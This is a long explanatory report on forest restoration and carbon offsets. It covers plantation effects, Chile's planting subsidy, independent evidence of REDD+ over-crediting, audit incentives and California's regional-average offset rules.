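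*Navigating the Complexity of Forest Landscape Restoration* (Nature-based Solutions Initiative, 2024) summarizes a study by Kate Parr and colleagues of AFR100, an initiative through which African countries pledge land for restoration. Countries had pledged 133.6 million hectares, and many had promised to restore more forest than their available forest land allowed. About 52% of tree-planting projects in Africa were in savannas, and almost 60% used non-native trees. The University of Liverpool's *‘Misguided’ reforestation programmes could threaten vast areas of tropical grasslands* (2024) estimates the threatened area at about the size of France. These figures are good evidence that projects are choosing the wrong land, but they do not measure how many species have disappeared as a result.

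Experts disagree about the size of the threat. Laestadius, who led the work on an early global map of restoration opportunities, told Mongabay that he expected intensively managed plantations to take at most a small fraction of the grasslands. Bond and Nicola Stevens, one of Parr's co-authors, were more worried. Stevens argued that countries would have to plant on grassland to keep their promises, because they had pledged much more land than their forests covered. Stevens is right if countries keep those promises, but governments had restored so little of the promised land by 2026 that many of these plantations may never exist.

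A carbon indicator might not reveal harm to biodiversity. In *Land availability and policy commitments limit global climate mitigation from forestation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) predicted that planting trees on savannas in subtropical Africa would increase soil carbon by an average of 0.18 tonnes per hectare a year, although the estimate varied widely between places. They still considered the land unsuitable for planting because of the risk to biodiversity.

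### Lost grazing and firewood

Land that looks unused on a map may feed someone's livestock or supply a village with firewood. If a programme fences it or plants it with timber trees, people have to take their animals elsewhere, walk further for fuel or buy what they used to collect.

Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*, mapped 195 million hectares where forest could return. They excluded cropland, towns, wetlands and places where albedo would cause net warming, but did not list pasture among the exclusions. Reforesting all of this land would directly affect an estimated 98 million people. When they also excluded land within an hour's walk of very poor communities, the area fell to 158 million hectares.

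These numbers show how many people could be affected, but not how many have already lost grazing or fuel. The smaller area of broadleaf trees in Himachal Pradesh's older plantations is a closer measure of lost firewood and fodder. Of the side effects of plantations, the loss of grazing and fuel is the least well measured. Satellites can show where trees have replaced grass, but researchers have to ask villagers how that affected their grazing.

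### Chile's planting subsidy

Chile offers the best test of how a planting incentive affects a whole landscape. From 1974 to 2012, its Decree Law 701 paid landowners 75% of the cost of planting trees and protected the planted land from expropriation. Several other South American countries used the law as a model. It restricted subsidies on land that had been native forest, but the government enforced this poorly. Some owners got around the rule by temporarily converting native forest to farmland, an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

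Between 1986 and 2011, the Chilean government paid $408 million to support planting on 912,000 hectares. Timber was profitable, and many owners would have planted without the subsidy. To estimate what would have happened without it, researchers built a model from satellite maps for 1986, 2001 and 2011 and estimates of what owners could earn from plantations, farming and native forest. They used more than 100,000 points across central and southern Chile to calculate how profits and land quality affected the chance that land would change use.

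They then simulated the period 1,000 times under each of three policies. The table shows the average changes.

| Simulated change, 1986–2011 | Subsidy with weak enforcement | No subsidy | Subsidy with native forest protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations | +1,266,000 ha | +1,225,000 ha | +1,254,000 ha |
| Native forest | −260,000 ha | −248,000 ha | −249,000 ha |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground | +9.40 million t | +9.44 million t | +10.02 million t |

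The weakly enforced subsidy added about 42,000 hectares of plantations, only 3% of the expansion over the period, so each additional hectare cost about 30 times the average payment. The subsidy also left about 12,000 hectares less native forest than there would have been without it. Plantations directly replaced most of this forest, but about 3,000 hectares would have grown back on shrubland and farmland.

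Total tree cover rose by about 29,000 hectares as a result. The model estimates a loss of 46,000 tonnes of carbon, with a margin of error of 87,000 tonnes, so the safest reading is that the subsidy made no detectable difference to carbon storage. The extra plantations did not store enough carbon to make up for the more carbon-rich forests they replaced. In the southern region of Los Ríos, native rainforest holds an average of 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while nearby plantations average 37 tonnes over a harvest cycle. The subsidy also slightly reduced the average number of plant species across the landscape.

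The version with native forest protected would have increased tree cover by about 28,000 hectares, almost as much as the weakly enforced subsidy. But it would have stored 573,000 more tonnes of carbon than no subsidy and avoided 78% of the species loss. An official who looked only at tree cover would have rated the weakly enforced subsidy slightly higher.

The researchers did not know which properties had received the subsidy, so they assumed in their model that it affected owners in the same way as any other increase in timber profits. They also had too little data to cover the law's first 12 years, and they did not count carbon in soil and roots. In the model, the subsidy caused less than 5% of the native forest loss between 1986 and 2011, because most of the conversion would have been profitable without it. Chile is therefore stronger evidence that tree cover is a misleading indicator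 than that this subsidy did great damage.

### How much suitable land is left?

Wang and colleagues estimated how much land would remain for new forest after excluding places where trees would threaten biodiversity, worsen water shortages or warm the climate by absorbing more sunlight. They found 389 million hectares, compared with 891 million and 678 million on two influential earlier maps. Forest on all of that land could store 39.9 billion tonnes of carbon by 2050. Using the same method, they estimated 91.1 billion and 63.4 billion tonnes for the earlier maps.

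Countries have pledged to create 229.7 million hectares of forest between 2021 and 2030, but suitable land is available for only about 120 million of them. The mismatch is greatest in Africa, which has pledged 115.5 million hectares but has 16 million hectares of suitable land. Europe and South America have pledged only 13% and 16% of their suitable land.

If countries planted everything they pledged, the new forest could store 21.4 billion tonnes of carbon by 2050, or 12.5 billion without the unsuitable land. The higher estimate of 40 billion tonnes also excludes unsuitable land. It exceeds 12.5 billion because countries have not pledged most of the suitable land, but Mongabay attributes the whole difference to environmental and social limits.

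Fesenmyer and colleagues' estimate of 195 million hectares is only half as large, partly because they included only places that could support at least 60% tree cover. They also compared four earlier global maps, which each showed at least 678 million hectares suitable for reforestation but all agreed on just 23 million. Anyone who uses one of these maps to find the best sites will probably also select some of its worst errors, as the regressional variant of Goodhart's law predicts.

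### When plantations make sense

People need wood, and Hua and colleagues found that plantations can produce more of it than native forests, although the evidence was limited. Selling timber can also give people a reason to look after their trees, as it did for some of the Philippine groups after their payments ended. In parts of central Chile, intensively managed plantations even store more carbon than the region's dry native forests.

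Supporters can also argue that plantations relieve pressure on natural forests by supplying wood that loggers would otherwise take from them. Andrew Balmford, senior author of Hua's study, thinks this is possible but says plantations need to be part of a land-use plan that protects valuable forests elsewhere. Chile lacked effective protection, and in the simulation with the actual subsidy, plantations replaced about 337,000 hectares of native forest in 25 years.

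That does not disprove the argument. The Chilean model assumed that more planting would not change the price of wood, so it could not detect any forest that cheaper wood had saved. Since Chile exports timber, some of the benefit might also have occurred in other countries. But a programme should not claim this benefit without evidence that logging in natural forests fell.

Plantations may earn less if too many countries choose them. Lewis and colleagues calculated that giving 45% of the restoration area to plantations would add 157 million hectares of plantations, and they expected the price of woodchip and paper products to fall as a result. They would still include plantations in a larger programme, but would put them in treeless regions and leave partly wooded land to recover naturally. This could prevent the kind of forest loss that happened in Chile, but if applied carelessly, it would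 put plantations on the grasslands that Parr and colleagues want to protect.

The evidence for plantations is strongest where wood is the main goal, the land is former farmland that would not return to forest by itself, and somebody enforces the protection of nearby native forest. Bentley and Coomes found that river flow also fell less when new forest replaced farmland than when it replaced idle land. Agroforestry may be a better choice for combining income with carbon storage. Farmers can still grow food between the trees, and Lewis and colleagues estimated that agroforestry stored about six times as much carbon as plantations.

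## Why did tropical forest projects receive too many carbon credits?

Planted trees can be counted, but projects that protect standing forest have traditionally earned credits for keeping deforestation below their developers' own forecasts. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have compared these forecasts with actual deforestation on similar unprotected land. Most of the projects slowed deforestation, but the broadest comparison suggests that together they claimed almost 11 times more than they achieved.

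### How to estimate deforestation that did not happen

Developers chose where to put their projects, so researchers can't simply compare protected forests with all the others. A very remote forest, for example, might lose few trees with or without a project. Researchers instead look for unprotected land that resembled the project site before the project began, and measure how much forest that land later lost. This gives them an estimate of what would have happened at the site without the project. The estimate reflects later changes in crop prices, laws and the weather, which forecasters can only guess in advance.

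One technique, synthetic control, combines several unprotected areas into one comparison for the whole project. Suppose that before a project started, its forest was losing 0.2% of its area each year. Area A was losing 0.1% and area B 0.5%, so an average weighted three quarters to A and one quarter to B was also 0.2%. After the project starts, A still loses 0.1% a year but B loses 0.9%, so the same weighted average rises to 0.3%, which is the estimate of what the project's forest would have lost each year without the project. In real studies, researchers choose the weights to fit several years of deforestation as well as features such as slope and distance from towns.

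No mixture fits perfectly, so some gap will appear even if a project does nothing. To see how large such gaps can get, researchers run placebo tests, repeating the calculation as if unprotected areas were projects. They treat a project's effect as statistically significant only if its gap is unusually large compared with the placebo gaps.

The other main technique, matching, compares much smaller pieces of land. A computer pairs each sampled plot inside the project with an unprotected plot that had a similar slope, travel time to town and history of forest loss. The project's estimated effect is the average difference in later forest loss between the two plots in each pair.

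Both techniques can give wrong results if developers chose their land for a reason missing from the data. If they had heard that a new road was coming, the comparison land might look identical on a map but be much less likely to be cleared. Statisticians call such a factor a hidden confounder, because it affects both where the projects are and how much forest would disappear.

### The first studies

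*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 projects with synthetic controls. Only four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls, and in only one was the difference larger than the placebo tests showed could arise by chance. Part of the explanation is that Brazil sharply cut deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012. Developers who had projected the earlier trend forward received credit for reductions achieved by the government.

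One project, on the land of the Suruí people, had a baseline lower than the forest loss in its synthetic control. Its planners had worked with local people to model how land use might change, whereas the other developers had relied on past trends. The project still lost a lot of forest because it could not keep out illegal loggers and miners.

Thales West had worked as a REDD+ developer and auditor, according to Mongabay. His next study, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), covered 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that only eight showed any evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the researchers estimated that 5.4 million of the 89 million expected credits, or 6.1%, represented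 additional benefits, according to the forest research centre CIFOR.

None of these six countries had cut deforestation nationally as Brazil had, so the researchers mainly blamed the methods for setting baselines. They suggested that some developers had assumed alarming deforestation trends would continue, without realizing that conditions had changed. The rules also fixed each baseline for about ten years, which discouraged corrections. Some developers may have deliberately inflated their baselines to sell more credits.

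*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic control to 52 projects in 12 countries. Some projects had several sites, so the analysis covered 66 units, according to the German research centre iDiv. Only 19% of the projects met the emission targets they had reported. Tang and colleagues estimated that real reductions in deforestation supported 13.2% of the tradable credits, or about one credit in every 7.6.

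The results varied widely between sites. Eos reports that 21 of the 66 units had significantly less deforestation than their controls, and that one site in the Brazilian Amazon cut deforestation by up to 99%. But 17% of the project areas lost more forest than their controls, and 35% of the projects had baselines ten times higher than the researchers' estimates. The worst baselines were especially common in Colombia.

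Tang and colleagues found greater overall benefits than earlier studies had, with the best results in Brazil and Africa. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, which found almost no effect in Brazil, and with the preprint of the 2023 study, which found no evidence of avoided deforestation at any of its African sites. So the studies' findings are much more consistent on over-crediting than on which projects worked.

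### Six evaluations of 44 projects

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Three evaluations used synthetic control and three used matching. For each project, the researchers averaged the available estimates of avoided deforestation and compared the result with the figure in the project's certified reports.

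On these averages, 36 of the 44 projects lost less forest than they would have without protection, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, one of them significantly. Over-crediting was easier to establish, and 32 of the 42 projects with more than one independent estimate claimed significantly larger reductions than they had achieved.

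These significance tests depend on how closely a project's evaluations agree. With at most five estimates per project, a modest disagreement can hide a real effect, so the small number of significant reductions doesn't mean the other projects failed. The evaluations also share some data and researchers. Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño led two of them, West led two more, and both are co-authors of the 2026 study. If the evaluations share an error, their agreement will make the estimates look more certain than they are.

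Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they achieved, but across all 44 projects the claimed benefit was 10.7 times the independent estimate (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio per project was 4.1 (2.7 to 7.0).

The two figures differ so much because of how Swinfield and colleagues calculated them. For the average, they worked out a ratio for each project and gave each one equal weight. They had to leave out projects that lost more forest than their controls, since a ratio makes no sense when the benefit is negative. For the aggregate, they added up all the claims and divided by the sum of all the estimated benefits, including the negative ones. Three invented projects show the effect:

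| Invented project | Claimed (ha) | Independent estimate (ha) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Medium | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| Large | 2,000 | −20 | None |
| All three | 2,500 | 130 | 19.2 |

The average ratio here is 4, but it covers only the first two projects, because a ratio can't be calculated for the large project, which had no benefit. The aggregate ratio is almost five times higher because it includes the large project, which accounts for most of the claims.

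The aggregate is the better measure of the effect on the atmosphere. The average is closer to what a buyer would get from a randomly chosen project, but it is too favorable because it leaves out the projects that seem to have achieved nothing.

Nine large issuers account for most of the excess. Without them, the aggregate ratio falls from 10.7 to about 4.0. The regressional variant of Goodhart's law would predict this, because an inflated baseline can itself make an issuer large.

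### Where the excess came from

For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues had enough data to break the excess into parts. They started with the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced its components, one at a time, with those the developers had used. The table gives the median across the 17 projects after each change.

| Ingredient changed | Avoided deforestation (% a year) | Share of the excess |
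|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | |
| Loss inside the project, as the developer measured it | 0.20 | +2% |
| The developer's reference area in place of the matched land | 0.64 | +57% |
| Loss in the reference area, adjusted to the developer's way of mapping | 0.35 | −37% |
| The developer's final baseline, after modelling | 0.95 | +78% |

The total gap is 0.77 percentage points a year (0.95 minus 0.18). Changing the reference area raised the estimate by 0.44 points, or 57% of the gap, and modelling raised it by 0.60 points, or 78%. Measurement inside the project added another 2%. These increases total 137% of the gap, and the adjustment in the fourth row subtracts 37%.

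That adjustment was necessary because developers and independent researchers mapped forest differently. Inside the project boundaries, the developers' maps typically showed 58% as much deforestation as the independent data. Project documents didn't report the loss in reference areas, so Swinfield and colleagues assumed the developers' maps would have missed the same share there. If so, the developers started with a lower rate of loss in the reference areas than the independent data showed, and their modelling must have raised it by more to reach the final baseline.

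The assumption matters a good deal. Without it, modelling would account for only the step from 0.64 to 0.95, or 40% of the excess. With it, the reference area and the mapping adjustment together account for about 20%. Both the land and the models seem to have contributed, but the data can't show which contributed more. Swinfield and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about the 78%, which is the share left over after the other steps. With only 17 projects, most of the separate effects were not statistically significant.

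In the study, the reference-area rate also comes from the years before the project began, while the rate on the matched land comes from the years after. Some of the 57% could therefore reflect a general fall in deforestation over time, as happened in Brazil, rather than a poor choice of reference area.

The choice of forecasting method can more than double the credits a project claims. Suppose a reference area lost 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6% of its forest in three successive years. A developer who uses the historical average will predict a loss of 0.5% a year, while one who extends the upward trend will predict an average of 0.9% a year over the next five years. If the project then loses 0.2% a year, the first developer can claim to have prevented a loss of 0.3% a year, and the second 0.7%. Either forecast might look reasonable when the developer makes it.

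### A reference area that was easier to reach

Project 958 in Peru shows how a reference area can mislead. Its developer chose land immediately outside the project, but people could reach that land in 13.8 hours on average, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. The reference area was also less forested, with 78% forest cover at the start of its evaluation period, compared with 95% for the project.

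Travel time matters because farmers and loggers usually clear the most accessible forest first. Researchers commonly reject a comparison if the two areas differ by more than a quarter of a standard deviation on any important feature. This reference area differed from the project by a full standard deviation in travel time and more than half of one in forest cover. The matched plots were scattered across Peru, many far from the project, but were almost identical to it on every feature the researchers measured.

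The other projects had similar problems. Swinfield and colleagues traced the reference areas of 17 projects from maps in the projects' documents. These areas were generally easier to reach than the projects and had less forest, at the start and in earlier years. About 82% of the projects used a reference area containing places easier to reach than anywhere in the project.

The reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% on the matched land. This difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that the reference areas were easier to reach is stronger than the evidence of how much easier access raised the baselines.

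Projects can receive too many credits without anyone being dishonest. Land next to a remote forest often lies between the forest and the nearest town, so a developer who simply picks neighbouring land may accidentally choose a reference area that is easy to reach. In the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, Tom Swinfield said many projects were at "far lower risk of deforestation" than their own evaluations had predicted.

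### A choice of approved methods

Developers could also choose which rules to follow. The 44 projects used four methods, all approved by Verra.

| Method | Required similarity of the reference area | Ways to forecast deforestation | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Within 10% of the project's range | Regression or historical average | 11 |
| VM0007 | Within 20% of the project's range | Regression, historical average or population growth | 15 |
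| VM0009 | No defined requirement | Regression | 3 |
| VM0015 | Within 10% of the project's range | Regression, historical average or simulation | 15 |

The rules for similarity between a project and its reference area apply to the causes of deforestation, such as access. Even the strictest rule is fairly loose because it limits the range of values, not the average. For example, a project's forest might be between 10 and 40 hours from town, with most of it more than 25 hours away, while a reference area with the same range could have most of its land less than 15 hours away.

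Developers who choose the method with the highest forecast would inflate their baselines even if every method were right on average. For example, if a forest would lose 0.4% a year without a project, and four methods give independent forecasts that are typically off by 0.2 percentage points in either direction, the highest forecast will be about 0.6% on average. If the forest actually loses 0.2% a year with the project, a developer using that forecast will claim to have prevented a loss of 0.4 points a year, double the true benefit of 0.2.

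Swinfield and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers tended to select methods that gave them higher estimates. Their own comparison is consistent with this. For most projects, the method used to issue credits greatly overstated the benefit, but another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible figure. In four projects, for example, VM0006 produced estimates not significantly different from the independent ones.

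Developers earned more from a higher number, and so did the certification bodies whose approval they needed. This incentive doesn't show what any particular developer intended. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*, a post by one of the researchers, describes the effect of this flexibility as sometimes inadvertent. A developer might try several models, distrust the ones that made the project look pointless and sincerely believe the rest. So it is hard to say how much of the over-crediting came from the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law and how much from the regressional one.

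### Do the industry's objections hold up?

Verra rejected the early findings. In its first reply to press reports in January 2023, it said that studies using synthetic controls "massively miscalculate" the impact of projects because they leave out local causes of deforestation. It followed with *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* in August 2023. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) gave the most detailed scientific critique in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and wanted West et al. (2023) retracted or heavily revised.

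People on both sides have interests in the outcome. Edward Mitchard works for the forest-mapping company Space Intelligence, and one of his co-authors sat on a Verra advisory group. Several people who wrote the 2026 synthesis founded or help run Canopy PACT, an initiative to bring more science into nature-based credit markets, and Swinfield advises a scheme that finances carbon storage in nature.

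The 2023 study covered only 24 projects, less than a quarter of those registered with Verra, and all were in six countries the researchers had chosen. Mitchard and colleagues were right that this is a weak basis for judging every project. Their objection applies much less to Tang and colleagues' 52 projects or Swinfield and colleagues' 44. Those samples aren't random either, because both studies had to leave out projects with too little public data, but they cover a large share of the early market.

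West and colleagues compared their estimates with the 89 million credits that developers had expected to earn, but the projects issued only about 65 million. Mitchard and colleagues also found an error in how the study converted hectares into carbon. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still implies that projects issued about 10 credits for every real one. Swinfield and colleagues avoided the first error by using the reductions in deforestation that projects had certified after monitoring.

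The most damaging objection to the 2023 study is that its comparison areas were poor. Each synthetic control contained one to nine circular areas, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from the project. For one project in the Congolese rainforest, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the control areas had any logging concessions.

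Mitchard and colleagues also showed that the results were unstable. The 2023 study had favored control areas whose surroundings were losing forest at a similar rate to the project's surroundings. When the critics removed this filter, seven project areas switched between success and failure. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. Of 30 project areas, 24 failed stricter tests of how well their controls had tracked deforestation before the projects began.

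These are good reasons not to trust the study's result for any single project, but weaker reasons to doubt over-crediting in general, because the matching studies don't depend on a handful of large circles. In their own matching analysis, Swinfield and colleagues matched each sampled point to one in the same country, ecosystem type and forest class. They repeated the matching 100 times with different samples and discarded any set that differed too much from the project. A distant plot can also be a better comparison than a neighbouring one, as Project 958 shows.

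**Unsuitable satellite data.** West and colleagues used Global Forest Change, a worldwide map of tree loss whose creators warn against using it to calculate exact areas. Mitchard and colleagues explained how its errors could hide a project's success. Suppose the map detects a certain share of real deforestation and also marks a certain share of intact forest as cleared. If both error rates are the same in the project and an equally large control area, then:

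measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

False alarms add similar amounts of measured deforestation to both areas, and missed clearings remove more from the area with more deforestation. Both errors make the areas look more alike.

In humid forests, the map's creators estimated a detection rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, which would make the measured benefit about 17% too low. Correcting for that would raise the 9.8% figure to only about 12%. But in the drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, an earlier study implied rates of 19% and 8%, which would make the measured benefit 89% too low. A project there could therefore have succeeded even though it appeared to fail.

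Swinfield and colleagues found that a public European Union satellite dataset on humid tropical forests detected more deforestation than the maps developers make for their own projects, contrary to the broader claim that public maps detect less. Across 36 project areas, the dataset showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' certified reports. The two sources did not differ significantly under a narrower definition that counted only long-term clearing.

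This answers the objection for humid forests, with two limits. The researchers could not repeat the test in reference areas, because developers had not reported the losses there. The dataset they tested also differs from the one Mitchard and colleagues had criticized, and does not cover dry woodland. The case for over-crediting no longer depends on Global Forest Change, since the matching studies didn't use it, but the results for dry forests in countries such as Tanzania and Zambia remain doubtful.

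Verra pointed out that independent studies had disagreed about the same 12 projects in Brazil. The 2020 synthetic control study found lower deforestation in 33% of them. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used matching and found lower deforestation in 92%. Verra considered the matching study more reliable and quoted its main result, that 40 projects had cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years.

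The 2026 synthesis supports Verra's preferred study on whether the projects reduced deforestation, since 36 of 44 seem to have done so. But they could still have received far too many credits, because a project can halve a low rate of forest loss while claiming to have prevented a much higher one.

Guizar-Coutiño later compared improved estimates with the projects' claims. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, found that 23 projects had claimed about 123,000 hectares of avoided deforestation and achieved about 32,000. The studies disagree about the size of the problem, but they all find one:

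| Study | Projects compared with their claims | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2023) | 18 | About 16, or 10 after corrections |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | 52 | About 7.6 |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026) | 23 | 3.9 |
| Swinfield and colleagues (2026) | 44 | 10.7 |

The ratios are not strictly comparable because the first two rows are in credits, the last two are in hectares, and each study covers a different set of projects. Two projects accounted for about half of the claims in Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues' sample, so adding or removing a few large projects could change that study's ratio considerably.

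### Hidden threats and leakage

Verra's remaining argument is that developers know things about their forests that satellite data doesn't show. If developers chose forests they knew were under threat, perhaps from land disputes or plans for new farms, the matched land would have been safer than the project forests, and the independent estimates would be too low.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. They compared it with travel time to the nearest city, the strongest influence they could measure on where projects were and how much forest disappeared. Five of the 23 projects had claimed no more than the researchers' estimate even before any adjustment for a hidden factor. The table shows how the results for the other 18 would change if a hidden factor had made the projects look worse than they were.

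| Strength of the hidden factor | Projects that still claimed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Equal to travel time | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 6 |

The researchers know of no factor this strong, and they conclude that hidden threats are unlikely to explain the over-crediting as a whole. That seems right, particularly because the projects with the largest excess remain over-credited even in the last row. The finding is less certain for some individual projects, since a hidden factor as strong as travel time would explain the over-crediting in five of the 18. The Congolese logging concession is the kind of local factor that could have this effect.

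The travel-time data also have weaknesses. Swinfield and colleagues used the time needed to reach a healthcare facility in 2019 as a rough guide to the land's economic value, but healthcare facilities aren't always near sawmills or cattle markets. Most of the projects began before 2019, so some may have changed the roads that those travel times depend on.

Leakage probably makes the independent estimates too generous. If a project shuts out a farmer who then clears land that researchers are using as a control, the control loses more forest and the project looks more successful. To limit this, Swinfield and colleagues excluded control plots within 5 kilometres of any REDD+ project, and Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues used a 15-kilometre buffer. The 2022 matching study found little sign of displaced clearing within 10 kilometres of project boundaries. None of these checks would detect logging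 that moves farther away, such as when a timber buyer responds to a new project by ordering from another province.

The synthesis also measured forest area, not carbon. Projects had to estimate how much carbon each hectare held, which could introduce errors beyond those in the baseline. The true ratio for tonnes of carbon dioxide could therefore be higher or lower than 10.7.

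## Why did verification not catch the errors?

Outside auditors approved the claims of these REDD+ projects before Verra issued the credits. Some audits were poor, but even careful auditors would have approved much of the over-crediting, because auditors check whether a project followed the rules, and the rules often produced the wrong number of credits. Two government schemes, in California and Australia, show this more clearly because researchers could compare the credits with public data on the trees.

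### Who pays whom

A project developer usually chooses its own auditor and pays the fee. The auditor's report goes to a registry, the organization that issues credits and tracks who owns them. The registry also charges the developer, often for each credit. A buyer then buys the credits from the developer and uses them to claim that it has cancelled out some of its emissions. Government schemes add a regulator, which approves the credits and lets companies use them to meet legal limits on pollution.

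Everyone involved can gain when a project is issued more credits. The developer has more to sell and the registry earns more fees, while an auditor known for rejecting claims may lose customers. The buyer has little reason to complain, because an inflated credit counts for as much as a sound one and a larger supply keeps the price down.

The rules also limit what an auditor can question. In California, for example, auditors check the developer's measurements of the trees. The baseline must be legal and financially feasible, but it doesn't have to reflect the owner's typical practice or intentions. So an auditor who learns that the owner never planned to log the forest can't reject the baseline for that reason.

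Errors can survive an audit in different ways. A developer may break a rule, for example by claiming credits for land that doesn't qualify, and the auditor may miss it. A developer may also follow every rule and still get the wrong number because a rule is flawed, so even a perfect audit would confirm the error. And sometimes nobody can observe the relevant fact, such as what a landowner would have done without the money. Stricter auditing would mostly help catch developers who break the rules.

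### How independent are the auditors?

The Canary reports that some auditors "relied on self-reporting by project staff" instead of checking for themselves. Thales West, a former auditor, told the outlet that inspections range from a two-day visit by one person to a week's work by a team. He doubts that government oversight would help if the incentives stayed the same, and points to corruption in the Clean Development Mechanism, an earlier offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025) also blames structural weaknesses in how organizations develop, issue and audit credits.

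This is reasonable evidence that the quality of inspections varies and that auditors have a motive to be lenient. It doesn't show how many bad credits lenient auditors let through. To find out, researchers would have to compare projects whose developers chose the auditor with similar projects whose developers did not. Even a strict auditor would have had to accept the highest baseline that any approved REDD+ method allowed.

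### How California's regional averages reward carbon-rich land

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) limits emissions from sources that produce about three quarters of the state's total. Companies can cover some of their emissions with offset credits, and more than 80% of the credits issued by September 2020 came from forests. The forests can be anywhere in the continental United States or parts of coastal Alaska. Most of the credits went to owners who promised to manage existing forest so that it would hold more carbon, for example by waiting longer between harvests.

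The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tried to prevent the kind of exaggeration that later became notorious in REDD+. Each owner estimates how much carbon the forest would hold over the next 100 years without the programme. The average of that estimate can't be lower than "common practice", the average for similar forests in the region, so no owner can claim that they would have cut down everything.

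The limit ended up serving as the baseline. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that 89% of the projects they analysed had chosen a baseline within 5% of common practice. This maximizes the credits an owner receives at the start, which before deductions are roughly:

upfront credits = (carbon per acre at the start − regional average per acre) × acres

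In California's offset programme, an owner whose forest already holds more carbon than the average can earn credits immediately, without planting a tree or cancelling a planned harvest. These upfront credits made up about 63% of all the programme's offset credits.

The formula is a bigger problem when the regional average describes a different kind of forest from the project's. In the Southern Cascades, the region with the most projects, CARB combined three areas with different climates. The region's average for mixed conifer forest is 121.8 tons of carbon dioxide per acre.

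| Area within the Southern Cascades | Average for mixed conifer forest (tons of CO₂ per acre) | Difference from regional average |
|---|---|---|
| Wetter western area | 150.5 | +28.7 |
| Second area | 120.6 | −1.2 |
| Third area | 100.6 | −21.2 |

An ordinary 10,000-acre forest in the western area could earn about 287,000 upfront credits before deductions. In the third area, a forest holding 15% more carbon than its neighbours would earn none. As one would expect, the region's projects are clustered in the west.

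To estimate the excess, Badgley and colleagues copied the details of 65 projects from public records, including the tree species on each. They found US Forest Service survey plots in the same region with a similar mix of species, and used the average carbon on those plots in place of CARB's average. By this estimate, 30.0 million of 102.1 million upfront credits, or 29.4% (90% confidence interval 20.1% to 37.8%), were unjustified. They valued the excess at about $410 million.

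That is an over-crediting ratio of about 1.4, far lower than the ratios for REDD+, but the two kinds of ratio measure different things. Badgley and colleagues accepted the assumption that each owner would have logged the forest down to the average, and corrected only the average. If some owners would never have logged, the actual over-crediting was larger.

The Mescalero Apache project in New Mexico is mostly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules allowed it to use the average carbon value for pinyon and juniper woodland. CARB's 2011 and 2014 protocols gave that average as zero, so any forest there would have been above average. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits. Badgley and colleagues estimate that none were justified, because the project started with less carbon than comparable forests. An auditor who checked the average against CARB's table would have found that the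 developer had used the number the rules specified.

Three projects on California's northern coast, however, received too few credits according to this method, which classified them as tanoak forest. Tanoak can take over after loggers remove the more valuable conifers, and Badgley and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of trees there will probably change again.

Of the 74 forest management projects, 72 started with more carbon than the common-practice average. This could happen without anyone cheating, because owners could look up the average and those below it had much less reason to apply. If land had entered the programme at random, we would expect about half the projects to start above the average, and errors in both directions might have largely cancelled out.

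CARB issued upfront credits because they help pay for expensive field surveys and reward owners for protecting forests with unusually large carbon stores. CARB also stated in its protocols that combining areas changed the regional average by no more than 10%, but the average for the western Cascades fell by 19%. In 2015, CARB updated its averages with the Forest Service and raised the one for New Mexico's pinyon and juniper woodland from zero to 8.74 tons per acre, but it kept the method for calculating credits.

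Protecting carbon-rich forest is a sensible aim, but it justifies paying only the owners who would otherwise have logged, and a regional average can't identify them. Mason (2026) complains that the protocols haven't had a scientific update in a decade, which is consistent with the dates in them. CARB must submit a report on offsets to the state legislature by 31 December 2026, and Climate Action Reserve, a registry, says the protocols must be reviewed by 1 January 2029.

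### Australia's modelled forests

Australia's most popular type of carbon project, human-induced regeneration, pays landholders to let native forest grow back. They do this without planting or sowing, mostly by reducing grazing by livestock and feral animals. Most projects are on dry rangeland that farmers never fully cleared. The rules require the entire credited area to become forest, with trees at least two metres tall covering at least 20% of the ground.

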